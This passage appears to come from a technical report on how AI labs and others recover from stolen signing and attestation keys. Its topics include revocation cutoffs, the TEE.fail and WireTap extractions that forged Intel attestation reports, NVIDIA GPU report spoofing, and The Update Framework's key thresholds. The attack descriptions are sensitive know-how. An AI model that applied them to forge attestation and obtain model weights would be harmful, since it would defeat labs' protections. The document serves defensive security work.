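| September 10 | March, May, August | June 15, September 1 |

No revocation date keeps all the honest releases and rejects all the malware, because the lab signed its August release between the thief's two files. June 1 is the best choice, though the lab would have to sign the August release again with its new key. But the lab has to know that the theft happened on June 1. If its logs start on July 1 and it picks that date instead, the June malware stays trusted. If a lab cannot date the theft, only a hard revocation is sure to reject everything the thief signed. OpenAI's revocation of its Mac certificate in May 2026 had the same effect as the January cutoff, since it also stopped genuine old apps.

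If a lab signs models without trusted timestamps, users cannot apply a cutoff. They have to reject everything signed with the old key or find other proof, such as a list of hashes of genuine models that the lab publishes elsewhere.

### How often the cutoff was wrong

In the 2018 study, Kim and colleagues measured this on Windows. They gathered 145,582 code-signing certificates from earlier research and the security company Symantec, then repeatedly checked the certificate authorities' revocation lists. They found 62 certificates with a wrongly chosen cutoff, which left the signatures on 402 pieces of malware valid after revocation.

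On average, authorities revoked compromised certificates 171.4 days after malware signed with them first appeared. The rules at the time gave an authority seven days, but that period started when someone reported the problem. Much of the delay may therefore have come before any report. Kim and colleagues estimated that even a large antivirus company could see only about 36.5% of the compromised certificates.

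Some revocations could not have reached Windows computers. The study found 788 certificates that gave no address for either a revocation list or an online query. Some authorities had also removed revoked certificates from their lists after the certificates expired, apparently treating them like website certificates. Removing them could make timestamped malware acceptable again.

*Certified Malware*, a 2017 study by Kim and colleagues, started with antivirus reports on 1,053,114 signed malicious files. It identified 72 certificates whose keys had probably been stolen. Eight of the publishers confirmed the theft, and five of those had not known about it. The study estimated that 80% of the abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after they were first used to sign malware. According to the slides for *The Broken Shield*, authorities had not revoked two thirds of the compromised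 certificates in the earlier study.

These figures describe Windows before 2018, and revocation may be faster now. But faster revocation doesn't solve the problem of choosing a cutoff date, because that requires knowing when the key was stolen, and nobody saw the theft.

### NVIDIA's expired certificates

In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later published some of the data it stole, including two code-signing certificates with their keys. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018. Within days, security researchers found malware and hacking tools signed with them.

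The expiry dates should have made the keys useless for signing new files, because a thief in 2022 could not get a genuine timestamp from 2018. But Windows made an exception for drivers, the programs that let an operating system control hardware. To keep old equipment working, it accepted drivers signed under certain older certificates even after the certificates had expired. Drivers run with some of the highest privileges on a computer, so a malicious driver can do more damage than an ordinary malicious program.

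Revoking the two NVIDIA certificates with a hard cutoff would have invalidated genuine old drivers along with the malware. Microsoft pointed administrators to a Windows feature that lets them specify which NVIDIA drivers a computer may load. This protected organizations that set it up, but few home users would have known how.

A lab could create the same weakness by making its model loader ignore key expiry dates so that old models still load. A thief with an expired key could then sign new models that also load.

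### A ten-minute certificate that kept working

Sigstore's short-lived certificates are meant to avoid the need for revocation. They last about ten minutes, and a verifier accepts either a trusted timestamp or an entry in Sigstore's transparency log as evidence that the signer signed within that time.

On December 3, 2026, the software security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that defeated this protection. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, someone who stole a single login token, the credential a publisher uses to get a certificate, could keep signing new files, and verifiers would accept the signatures long after the certificate had expired. The token could therefore be about as useful to a thief as a long-lived signing key, the kind of key Sigstore was supposed to make unnecessary.

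Chainguard found the flaw with a testing system that uses AI models, and human engineers reviewed the result. The company reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day, eleven days before the public disclosure.

The flaw was in the software that users run to check signatures, so the fix protects only those who install it. A lab that signs with Sigstore should tell its users which versions are safe. If someone has stolen one of the lab's login tokens, the lab should assume that old verifiers may accept forgeries in its name, even if the token expired long ago.

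### Owners who replace a key without revoking it

Someone also has to request a revocation, and the Heartbleed bug, announced on April 7, 2014, showed how often nobody does. The bug was in OpenSSL, encryption software that many websites used, and it let outsiders read parts of a server's memory without leaving a trace. That memory could include the site's secret key, so every affected site needed to fix its software, get a new certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

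*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) tracked the million most popular websites through roughly weekly scans. Its test could recognize servers that had once run the flawed software, even if their owners had since repaired it, and it identified 107,712 certificates that owners should have replaced. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced only 27% of these certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

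Owners who replaced certificates because of Heartbleed had still not revoked 60% of the old ones. Anyone who had stolen one of those keys could keep impersonating the site, in some cases until 2020. Replacing the certificate achieved nothing in 4.1% of cases, because the new one used the same key. Revocations fell every weekend, and 95% of certificate authorities' revocation lists were less than a day old, so Zhang and colleagues attributed the delays in revocation to people rather than to the lists.

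These numbers are from 2014, when administrators replaced most certificates by hand. A lab can still make the same mistake, because its own apps and servers work normally once it has installed the new key. The old key remains a danger only on other people's computers, where the lab won't notice it.

### What it costs to revoke

The CA/Browser Forum's rules require a certificate authority to revoke a website certificate within 24 hours of learning that someone else has its private key. For less serious faults, the rules recommend revoking within 24 hours and require it within five days. Short-lived certificates are exempt because they expire soon enough to need no revocation.

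Authorities have repeatedly missed these deadlines because their customers were not ready. In July 2024 DigiCert found that it had checked some customers' control of their domains incorrectly. One of its methods has the customer publish a random value in the domain's public records (DigiCert, 2024). In some cases the value lacked a required underscore. DigiCert told customers it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours. After discussing the likely disruption with browser makers, it extended the period to 120 hours, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* (2024).

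One customer, Alegeus, which runs software for health-benefit accounts, obtained a temporary court order forbidding DigiCert to revoke its certificates. Obeying the order could have broken industry rules and led browsers to stop trusting DigiCert. BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test* reports that DigiCert finished revoking all 83,267 affected certificates within 120 hours.

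GoDaddy's mass revocation in October 2026 was almost five times as large. An outsider had noticed that the certificates contained the wrong policy identifiers and links, so they did not match GoDaddy's published policy. Nobody had stolen a key. GoDaddy counted 404,607 affected certificates and had until 23:45 UTC on October 18 to revoke them. Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy* records that the company had revoked 170,566 by then, or 42%, although it had been contacting customers since October 14 and used email, text messages and phone calls.

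*GoDaddy Revoking 404,607 TLS Certificates Following Compliance Failures* (Baran, 2026) cites a customer notice saying that GoDaddy finished the revocations on October 21. *403 643 сертификата — в мусор* (Antipov, 2026) gives the corrected total as 403,643, of which GoDaddy revoked 378,067 and the rest had already expired. Gibraltar's government confirmed that some of its websites were affected. Visitors could see security warnings on sites that nobody had attacked, and the government advised them not to click past them. GoDaddy also reminded customers that getting a new certificate was not enough, because a server could still be presenting the old one.

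Smaller authorities had similar trouble in 2026. SSL.com revoked certificates in April after a fault in how it checked domains, and its *Compliance Update* (2026) stressed that there had been no compromise. In July the Greek authority HARICA had to revoke certificates issued over almost four months, according to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026). Some administrators who had already renewed theirs because of an earlier HARICA incident had to do so again.

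Leaked keys do not always get a faster response than paperwork errors. In early 2025, after a leak of data from Fortinet's network equipment, a researcher reported certificates with exposed keys to GoDaddy on a Friday and Saturday. According to hanno's Bugzilla report, *GoDaddy*, the company had still not revoked them when the report was posted. The first email listed 31 certificates, but GoDaddy's reporting address did not accept attachments.

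Automation makes mass revocation much easier. Mozilla requires certificate authorities to rehearse one every year. In its 2026 exercise, Let's Encrypt (2026), a nonprofit authority, pretended to have missed a rule change, revoked certificates on a test system and planned to signal customers' software to renew their certificates immediately. Where that software works, a website can change certificates without visitors noticing.

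A lab cannot replace its app certificates this way, because each user's copy carries the old signature until the user installs an update. OpenAI therefore gave its Mac users about a month to update.

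## What happens when hardware attestation keys are extracted?

A lab can replace its own signing keys, but not the attestation keys inside the processors it uses. In 2025 researchers extracted such keys from Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment and forged attestation reports that passed Intel's checks. The attack required physical access to a server, but any server of the right type would work, including one the attacker had bought. A lab that sends its model weights to every machine with a valid report could therefore lose them to an attacker who has no physical access to its data centers.

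### What a verifier checks

Before a lab's key service releases the key to encrypted weights, it has to satisfy itself that the server asking for it runs approved software in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The check goes roughly like this:

1. The service sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The program inside the TEE generates a key pair and asks the processor for a report that includes a hash of the random number and the new public key.
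3. The processor adds its firmware version and the measurements (hashes) of the software it loaded, and signs the report.
4. The service follows the certificates from the signing key up to the chip maker's root.
5. It checks that the maker has not revoked any of the certificates.
6. It compares the firmware version with the maker's list of patched versions. Intel's verification software returns a status such as `UpToDate` or `OutOfDate`.
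7. It checks that the random number is the one it sent, and that the measurements match software the lab has approved.
8. It encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key and sends it.

The random number makes sure that the report is fresh, since a recording of an old report would contain a different number.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's measurement covers what a virtual machine has in memory when it starts. Changing one byte of that memory changes the measurement, but files and code loaded later, usually including model weights, do not affect it. To cover the weights, Imamura (2026) describes in *Attestable Audit* a measured server program that hashes them as it loads them and includes the hash in the attestation evidence.

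Intel machines have one more key in the chain, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel certifies each machine's PCK, and the machine uses it to sign its attestation key. According to Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4*, the PCK depends on both the processor and its trusted computing base (TCB), the hardware and software that the protection relies on. A patched machine therefore gets a new PCK and a new certificate.

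A thief with the PCK of an up-to-date machine can pass nearly all of these checks. The thief gets the random number from the service, can copy the approved measurements from a genuine release, and holds a key that Intel has certified for a current version. Only the revocation list can expose the forgery, and it will not include the key until someone discovers the theft and tells Intel.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

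Researchers published the WireTap attack on September 30, 2025. It worked against Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, on servers with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers took an attestation key from a machine with fully trusted status. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. According to the essay, the researchers tested the key against four blockchain networks that relied on attestation to decide which computers could join. They used a forged report to join the test version of one, Secret Network, and received the secret that its members share.

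Four weeks later, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, LLC published TEE.fail, which worked on newer servers. It also took under $1,000 of equipment, although an earlier estimate for this kind of attack had been around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report different results for the three chip makers:

| Maker | Product | What the researchers obtained |
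|---|---|---|
| Intel | SGX, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine | The PCK of a machine with `UpToDate` status, and with it the ability to forge reports |
| AMD | SEV-SNP, which also protects a whole virtual machine, on Zen 5 processors | Signing keys that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, but not AMD's attestation key |
| NVIDIA | Confidential Computing for its AI accelerators (GPUs) | No NVIDIA key, but the ability to pass off another computer's GPU report as their own |

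Asad and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers combined firmware flaws to extract the secret used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. The researchers could then forge attestation reports for those chips.

TEE.fail describes a test in which a forged Intel report with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level. That level covers the signature and the firmware version, not whether the software is trustworthy. A service that compared the measurements with its own list would have rejected this forgery, but a forger could get past that check by copying measurements from the list.

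The NVIDIA result matters more for AI companies. A GPU's attestation report shows that the GPU is genuine but doesn't tie it to a particular computer. The processor's TEE has to make that connection, and Chuang and colleagues had already broken that TEE. They ran a language model chat interface and a tool for hosting programming notebooks without any TEE protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. Requiring reports from both the processor maker and NVIDIA therefore adds little if the GPU report can come from any computer.

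The researchers knew of no use of the attack in the wild. However, a forged report has a valid signature, so a key service would log it as an ordinary success. A lab would have a better chance of noticing a forgery if it recorded the chip's identity with every key release. It could then look for chips it doesn't recognize, or for one chip that appears to be in two places.

### What this means for prompts and weights

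Intel and AMD give each machine its own key, so extracting one key does not expose secrets on other machines. When a researcher claimed in 2024 to have extracted a root key from some older Intel processors, Intel (2024) replied that the key was encrypted and that, even if someone decrypted it, it would apply only to the system under attack. However, the thief can choose which machine to break. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, points out that breaking one machine can be enough to deceive every service that accepts that type of machine, because a verifier cannot tell whether a stolen key signed a report.

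The essay notes that Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so a thief with the right processor could run it at home and get an attestation that looks like one from Google's cloud. Someone could also take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before a company installs the machine, then use it later. A user named Elod asked about this risk on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*.

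In private inference, where users check the server before they send a prompt, an attacker with an extracted key can collect prompts only until the users' software stops accepting that key. But a single forged report is enough to steal model weights. A lab should therefore be stricter about which machines may receive weights than about which may answer prompts.

TEEs are still useful after these findings because they make it much harder for another customer on the same server, or a hacker who has taken over the cloud company's software, to read a lab's weights. But the lab has to trust whoever can open the server. Asad and colleagues point out that the same company usually runs the host software and houses the machine, so under AMD's design customers have to trust that company with the hardware but not with the software.

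### How Intel and AMD responded

Intel acknowledged that the *TEE.fail* (2025) research extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but maintained that such physical attacks are out of scope. It told the researchers that it could not fix the problem in current processors with microcode, the low-level software that updates a chip, because the weakness is in the hardware that encrypts memory. According to the paper, AMD also considered such attacks out of scope and planned no firmware update.

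Both makers had already excluded physical attacks from the security guarantees for their server processors. Many customers nevertheless used server TEEs because they did not want to trust whoever had the machine. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted data differently on every write. Chuang and colleagues call the server design a step back. Intel made the change to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

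AMD's firmware now checks at startup for a related kind of memory tampering and includes the result in the attestation report. This does not stop TEE.fail, which reads memory traffic. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could run a machine or began to, so a valid report alone was not enough to join.

Intel has been working on a way to prove who owns a machine. Benny_Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements* announced a first version of Intel's tool, which could only extract a machine's identity. By July 2026 Intel also had tools to create, sign and check the ownership statements.

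In the essay's comparison, written in the first half of 2026, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS signed statements that a protected workload was running in their cloud. AWS customers still rely on Amazon itself, because its Nitro system does not encrypt memory the way the chip makers' products do. Google signed such statements for a limited service that runs customers' containers but not for ordinary protected virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on that. Smaller hosting companies had nothing comparable.

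### What TCB recovery can fix

Chip makers can respond to patchable flaws with TCB recovery. Afterward, Intel's verification software reports unpatched machines as `OutOfDate`. The PCK changes with the patch, so a key stolen through the old flaw stays tied to the old version, and verifiers that require the new version will reject it.

The changeover is slow by default. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists a recovery for TDX that Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026. Verifiers that request "early" data from Intel's service got the new rules that day. Those on the standard setting will get them on February 10, 2027, a year after the flaws became public. In December 2026, a key service on the standard setting may still treat a machine without the February patches as up to date.

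Intel's delay gives owners time to patch. Some fixes need a restart and new startup software from the computer's manufacturer, so a service that makes the switch on the first day may lock out many uncompromised machines. A lab can justify the early setting for the key to its most valuable weights, since it can require its hosts to patch before they receive anything.

Recovery also fails if a service keeps accepting out-of-date machines. sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes PowerDVD, a Blu-ray playback program that relied on SGX to protect the keys that decrypt films. The program accepted out-of-date machines because it was impractical to expect users to update their computers' startup software. Researchers extracted attestation keys from one such machine and used them to obtain the film keys.

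Patches don't stop TEE.fail, because an attacker can install every update on a machine, wait for Intel to certify the new key and extract that one too. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix needs new memory-encryption hardware and that waiting for it is not realistic as of 2026.

### Withdrawing trust from one machine

If a lab knows which chip's key has leaked, the chip's maker can revoke its certificate. Someone has to report the leak first, and Sakurai warns that the maker may take time to act. In a forum post, Elod asked Intel which recovery steps it supports, how long they take and when verifiers would start to reject the old key. The post had 244 views and no replies when the page was archived.

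A machine's owner can also act without waiting for the maker. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a signed statement that a machine with a particular identity number belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. A verifier that trusts the signer compares the number in the statement with the one in the machine's certificate. Reports from a thief's own server fail this check because the server has no such statement.

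*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by Intel engineers, defines no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Endorsements expire, and the draft advises owners to keep their validity periods short and renew them when Intel carries out a TCB recovery, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. An owner can also put each group of machines under its own intermediate certificate, then cancel the whole group's endorsements by revoking that certificate.

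The owner re-keys a machine by factory-resetting SGX. This gives the machine a new identity number, and the old endorsement no longer corresponds to any machine. Re-keying works well at installation, because if the owner resets a second-hand server before endorsing it, a key extracted earlier will not match the endorsement.

If a key is stolen from a server that already has an endorsement, resetting the server is not enough. The thief has a key for the old identity and may have a copy of the old endorsement, and the two still match. A verifier that accepts any unexpired endorsement would let the thief in, possibly for years. The owner would need to make verifiers accept only the newest endorsement, revoke the certificate that signed the old one, or get Intel to revoke the stolen key's certificate. The order of the steps may also matter, because Intel registers a machine only if it is genuine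 and Intel has not revoked it.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor lets any organization run a small certificate authority that signs a certificate for the permanent identifier of each of its processors. A verifier does the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the organization's certificate matches the one in the chip maker's evidence. Sakurai chose the identifier over the attestation key because the key changes with every patch, so each patch would require new certificates. Someone who steals the key from a machine at home cannot use it to impersonate the organization's machines, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from.

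TEE Anchor has an ordinary revocation list, so the organization can immediately stop trusting a machine that has been compromised, sold or retired. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, and looking up revocations added less than 1 millisecond. The design covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, but Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware existed yet.

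| Remedy | Who acts | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCB recovery | The chip maker, then every machine's owner | Keys stolen through a flaw that a patch fixes | Physical attacks on patched machines |
| Revoking one chip's certificate | The chip maker | Reports signed with that chip's stolen key | Stolen keys that nobody has reported |
| Intel's ownership endorsement, with a factory reset | The machine's owner | Reports from machines without an endorsement | A stolen key whose old endorsement has not expired |
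| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages machines | Reports from machines it has not certified or has revoked | Attackers who reach its machines, or who reached the chips before it bought them |

Intel's approach does better on TEE Anchor's last weakness. Sakurai excludes attacks on an organization's own machines and supply chain, and lists resettable identifiers as future work. Both methods also create a new key to protect, the endorsement key. Anyone who steals it can certify their own machine as part of the organization's fleet.

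### When old certificates have to be reissued

Services use most attestation reports only once. If a chip's key leaks, the lab has to find out which weights it released to that chip, but it has no reports to reissue. Other reports stay in use for a long time. Imamura proposes running a software build or a safety test inside a TEE and keeping the signed report as a certificate. An AI lab could test a secret model's resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text the model reads) and give customers a certificate that ties the score to the hash of the weights. Customers check the same certificate many times, so it contains no fresh random number.

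Imamura explains that such a certificate is valid only while verifiers trust the TCB version that produced it. After a recovery, the old certificate fails, and the company has to run the computation again on a patched machine. Rerunning a test takes computing time, but rerunning a build can also require redeploying the program, because the new build may differ slightly from the one already in use. A reproducible build, which gives exactly the same file every time, avoids the redeployment.

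A physical weakness does not trigger a recovery, so old certificates still pass verification, and the people who rely on them have to decide whether to trust them. The most important factor is whether anyone with a reason to cheat had physical access to the machine. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company, for this reason. If a lab tested its own model on its own servers, a cautious customer would ask for a new test elsewhere. If a particular chip's key has leaked, the company should reissue everything that chip signed, except certificates that a trusted timestamp proves existed before anyone could have taken the key.

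### Keystone's wallets

Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. Buyers could use its website to check that a device was genuine. The page showed an encrypted code, the device decrypted it with a key that Keystone had installed during manufacturing, and the owner typed in the result. In its *Device Verification Guarantee*, Keystone told owners that a pass confirmed "that your hardware and firmware are genuine and untampered".

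On October 20, 2026, Keystone discovered that an attacker had broken in through a data-monitoring tool on its website and obtained this key. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) explains that anyone with the key could build counterfeit wallets that pass the check and steal their users' money. The key did not protect the cryptocurrency in genuine wallets, so existing owners were not directly at risk. Keystone had not reported any counterfeits or thefts.

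Keystone could not update the devices it had already made, because they store the key in memory that can be written only once and their firmware does not accept a second key. New devices will get a new key, and Keystone decided to destroy the 18,835 unsold devices that had the old one.

Keystone told customers that a device delivered before October 20 can be considered genuine if it passes the check, and that anyone who received one with the old key after that date should contact the company before using it. October 20 is the day Keystone found the intruder and blocked their access. The company has not said when the intruder first got in, so a counterfeiter could have started work before the cutoff.

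Keystone's October 20 cutoff is reasonable if the intruder had access for only a few days, because building and shipping a fake device takes time and no counterfeit is likely to have arrived by then. If the access lasted months, Keystone is telling some owners to trust devices that they should not. The intruder also took the names and shipping addresses of 25,964 buyers, which would help someone mail fake wallets to known owners. And a delivery date proves nothing about a second-hand device, since the seller can give any date. Until Keystone can show when the access began, it would be safer to tell owners that a pass no longer proves much by itself, and to confirm recent purchases from its own sales records.

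Keystone also announced the theft in two parts, telling customers about the shipping data on October 24 and about the key on October 26. Someone whose wallet arrived in those six days had no reason to doubt the check.

The wallets all had the same key, but each server processor has its own, so Intel or AMD can revoke one chip without affecting the rest. However, Sakurai notes that the maker knows either a chip's attestation key or the secret used to derive it. If someone stole those secrets for a whole generation of processors, AI labs would be in the position of Keystone's customers and would have to rely mainly on their own records of where each machine came from to tell real ones from fakes. Few labs could afford to scrap their hardware as Keystone did.

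### Checking international agreements through chips

Some researchers have proposed using attestation to check compliance with international agreements on AI. Chips would sign reports of what they had computed, such as how much computing power a training run had used, and other governments could check the reports without seeing the model. Attestation keys would have to meet stricter requirements for this purpose than for a lab's own use, because each side may distrust the people who control them.

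The country under inspection has the chips, plenty of time and a motive to open its own servers, and it can easily afford the $1,000 that an attack like TEE.fail requires. A lab can respond to TEE.fail by accepting only machines that a trusted cloud company endorses, but rivals would have little reason to believe an endorsement from the country they are checking. They would probably want the chips in a neutral place, or under seals and cameras that their own inspectors control.

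The inspected country has the opposite worry, that a rival government with power over the chip maker could have it sign firmware that misreports what the chips did or leaks what they were computing. The chips would run it, because a processor accepts any firmware with a valid signature from the maker. The essay on TEEs raises a similar possibility for ordinary cloud customers, that a US national security letter could force a maker to hand over chip keys. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand, and the US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay calls the idea speculative, but a government that buys its chips from a rival's companies would still have to consider it.

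One answer is to require two signatures on the firmware, so that neither side can change it alone. Each side would also have to read the source code and build it to confirm that it matches what they signed. Cloud customers cannot do this today. Google signs the firmware of its protected virtual machines but had not published the source code when the essay appeared, so a customer could confirm that a file came from Google but would struggle to find out everything it did. Hardware that protects its keys even when someone takes it apart would help with the inspected country's side of the problem. Researchers are working on open designs, but they are years away.

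Inspectors could rely less on keys by rerunning a sample of the reported work on computers they trust. The essay makes the general point that when several operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But each operator has to see the data, and keeping it secret was a main reason for using attestation.

The parties would also have to agree in advance on who may declare a key compromised. If the maker revoked a country's chips, that country would lose its evidence of compliance, even if no one had stolen a key. The parties could require an accuser to prove the compromise by signing a message with the chip's key, as the researcher who found eMudhra's weak keys did with each of them. But if the accuser is the chip's maker, or a government that can give it orders, the signature would not prove a leak, because the maker may have had the secret all along.

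## How can a signing system survive the loss of a key?

Many signing systems depend on one key, and whoever steals it can sign anything its owner could. A lab can split the authority among several keys, so that a thief who steals one can do little with it and the lab can use the others to replace it. The best-known design of this kind is The Update Framework (TUF), a set of rules and free software for delivering updates. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues developed it after finding that existing update systems had little or no defense against a stolen key, and described it in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010).

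In August 2008, intruders reached the server on which Fedora, a version of Linux, signed its software. Fedora replaced its key but sent users the new one in a package signed with the old key, which the intruders might have had. The same month, intruders reached a signing system at Red Hat. Special hardware kept them from copying the key remotely, but they got the system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat an attacker who can get any file signed as if they had the key.

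### Four roles

TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. Each role signs a small file with an expiry date:

| Role | Contents of its file | Where its keys belong | What a thief with only this role's keys can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles | Offline, rarely used | Everything |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the genuine downloads | Offline | Nothing at once |
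| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Offline if possible | Nothing at once |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the current snapshot | Online, signing often | Hide new updates for a while |

The user's update program checks the root file, the timestamp, the snapshot, the targets file and the download, in that order. To install malware, a thief needs either the root keys or the keys for all three other roles. This may be easier in practice, because some projects automate the timestamp and snapshot roles and keep both keys on a server. An intruder on that server would then need only the targets keys.

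Expiry dates stop an attacker from showing a client the same old files forever. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp file expire after perhaps a day or two and the root file after several years, since frequent use would expose the root keys.

The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. In a prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so that a signature from one developer's key would not be valid for another's library. The snapshot file, which has to list every role, grew to about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. An AI lab has far fewer products, so it could give each model family its own key with little overhead.

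### Losing the online key

Suppose a lab uses TUF to send model files to customers' servers. Its timestamp file expires after a day and its snapshot after a week. On June 1 a thief copies the timestamp key. The thief also controls a mirror, a server that carries copies of the lab's files, from which some customers download. (The dates are invented.)

On June 2 the lab publishes a corrected model. The thief keeps signing fresh timestamps that point to the June 1 snapshot, so customers who use that mirror see no update. The thief cannot send them a tampered model, because its hash is not in the targets file. The thief also cannot bring back an old release, because the client rejects version numbers lower than those it has already seen. On June 8 the snapshot expires, and the client stops and reports a possible attack.

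To replace a stolen timestamp key, the people who hold the root keys sign a new root file that names a new timestamp key. Clients look for a new root file at the start of every update, so they switch as soon as they reach an honest server. Under The Update Framework's specification, clients also delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files, because a thief could have set the version numbers so high that the lab's next genuine files would look old.

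### Losing a root key

Suppose the lab has three root keys and clients require signatures from two. A thief who copies one key can't meet that requirement, because clients count each key only once. The lab creates a replacement key and uses the other two keys to sign a new root file that lists all three. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes this use of the remaining keys. Clients accept the new file only if enough keys from the old list and enough from the new list have signed it. The two remaining keys are on both lists, so their signatures meet both requirements.

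A server that has been switched off for a year may still have version 3 of the root file when the lab is on version 6. It downloads versions 4, 5 and 6 in order and checks each against the one before. This lets it catch up without help, but it trusts the version 3 keys until it has done so. A thief who had collected two of those keys and controlled the server's connection could give it a false version 4, so a lab should destroy retired root keys.

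If a thief gets two current root keys, the damage is much worse because the thief can appoint new keys for every role. The lab then has to send its customers a new root file by some other route, such as a new installer. The specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware, and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible". If the lab merely loses two keys, say because two devices break, the loss doesn't let anyone attack its customers. But the lab cannot sign a new root file either, so updates stop when the current one expires.

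### The arithmetic of thresholds

Suppose a lab has *n* keys, clients require *k* signatures, and the lab loses each key independently with probability *p*. Assume the worst about a lost key: a thief has it and the lab can no longer use it. The chance that the thief has enough keys to sign is the chance of losing *k* or more:

*P*(thief can sign) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), for *i* from *k* to *n*

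Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys out of *n*. The lab has too few keys left to sign if it loses more than *n* − *k* of them, so the chance of that is the same sum starting from *i* = *n* − *k* + 1.

With a 2-of-3 threshold, both sums start at two lost keys and equal 3*p*² − 2*p*³. With a 3-of-5 threshold, both start at three lost keys and equal 10*p*³ − 15*p*⁴ + 6*p*⁵.

| Signatures required | Thief can sign, *p* = 1% | Lab cannot sign, *p* = 1% | Thief can sign, *p* = 10% | Lab cannot sign, *p* = 10% |
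|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.86% | 0.86% |

Samuel and colleagues consider requiring signatures from both of two keys enough to give a small project some protection. This protects against theft better than requiring two of three, but it nearly doubles the chance that the owner cannot sign, compared with a single key. Adding a third key while still requiring only two signatures mostly solves that problem.

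Replacing keys regularly also helps, even if nobody has noticed a theft. If each key has a 1% chance of theft per year and the lab never replaces any, *p* reaches 9.6% after ten years, and the chance that a thief has two of the three keys is 2.6%. If the lab replaces all three every year, the chance that a thief ever holds two current keys in those ten years is about 0.3%.

These figures hold only if the keys are compromised independently. Suppose one build system can request signatures from every key, and an intruder takes over that system with probability *s*. The chance that the intruder or a thief can sign is then *s* + (1 − *s*) times the earlier figure. If *s* and *p* are both 1%, this is 1.03% for 2 of 3 and 1.00% for 3 of 5, about the same as for a single key. Even if *s* is only 0.1%, the risk for 3 of 5 is about a hundred times the figure in the table. Putting each key in its own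 hardware security module (HSM) does not change this, because the intruder only has to request signatures.

The lab can fix this by ensuring that no single system can reach *k* keys. If the build system can reach two of the five, an intruder still needs one of the other three, and the total risk falls to about 0.03%.

Keys can also fail together because the same software created them, as in eMudhra's key ceremony. Samuel and colleagues recommend generating keys of different types with different software, although their own program supported only one type.

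### Keys in hardware

Since June 1, 2023, public certificate authorities have had to ensure that customers generate, keep and use their code-signing keys in a hardware module. Before that, a company with an ordinary certificate could create the key in software and copy it freely. Entrust's *CA/Browser Forum Updates Requirements for Code Signing Certificate Private Keys* (2022) gives the minimum standard for the module as FIPS 140-2 Level 2, a US government standard, or Common Criteria EAL 4+, an international one.

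A company can also pay a signing service to hold the key in the service's own hardware. The service must require multi-factor login before it signs, according to *Private key storage for Signing Services*, and its staff may not browse the web on the system that hosts the service. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) limits certificates issued since March 1, 2026, to 460 days, which shortens the time a thief can use a key that nobody has reported stolen.

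The rules do not cover every key an AI lab might use. They would not have kept OpenAI's Mac key out of its build workflow, because Apple issues Mac certificates under its own rules. They also do not cover key pairs that a lab creates itself to sign models or approve deployments. OpenAI did list Windows certificates among those in the repositories that intruders reached in May 2026. If the rules applied to those certificates, the repositories should have held only a login to a signing service or device, but OpenAI did not say whether that was the case.

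### Keys that last ten minutes

Sigstore issues certificates that last ten minutes, and signers discard their keys after use. The project argues that owners struggle to protect a key for years and that revocation "doesn't scale well".

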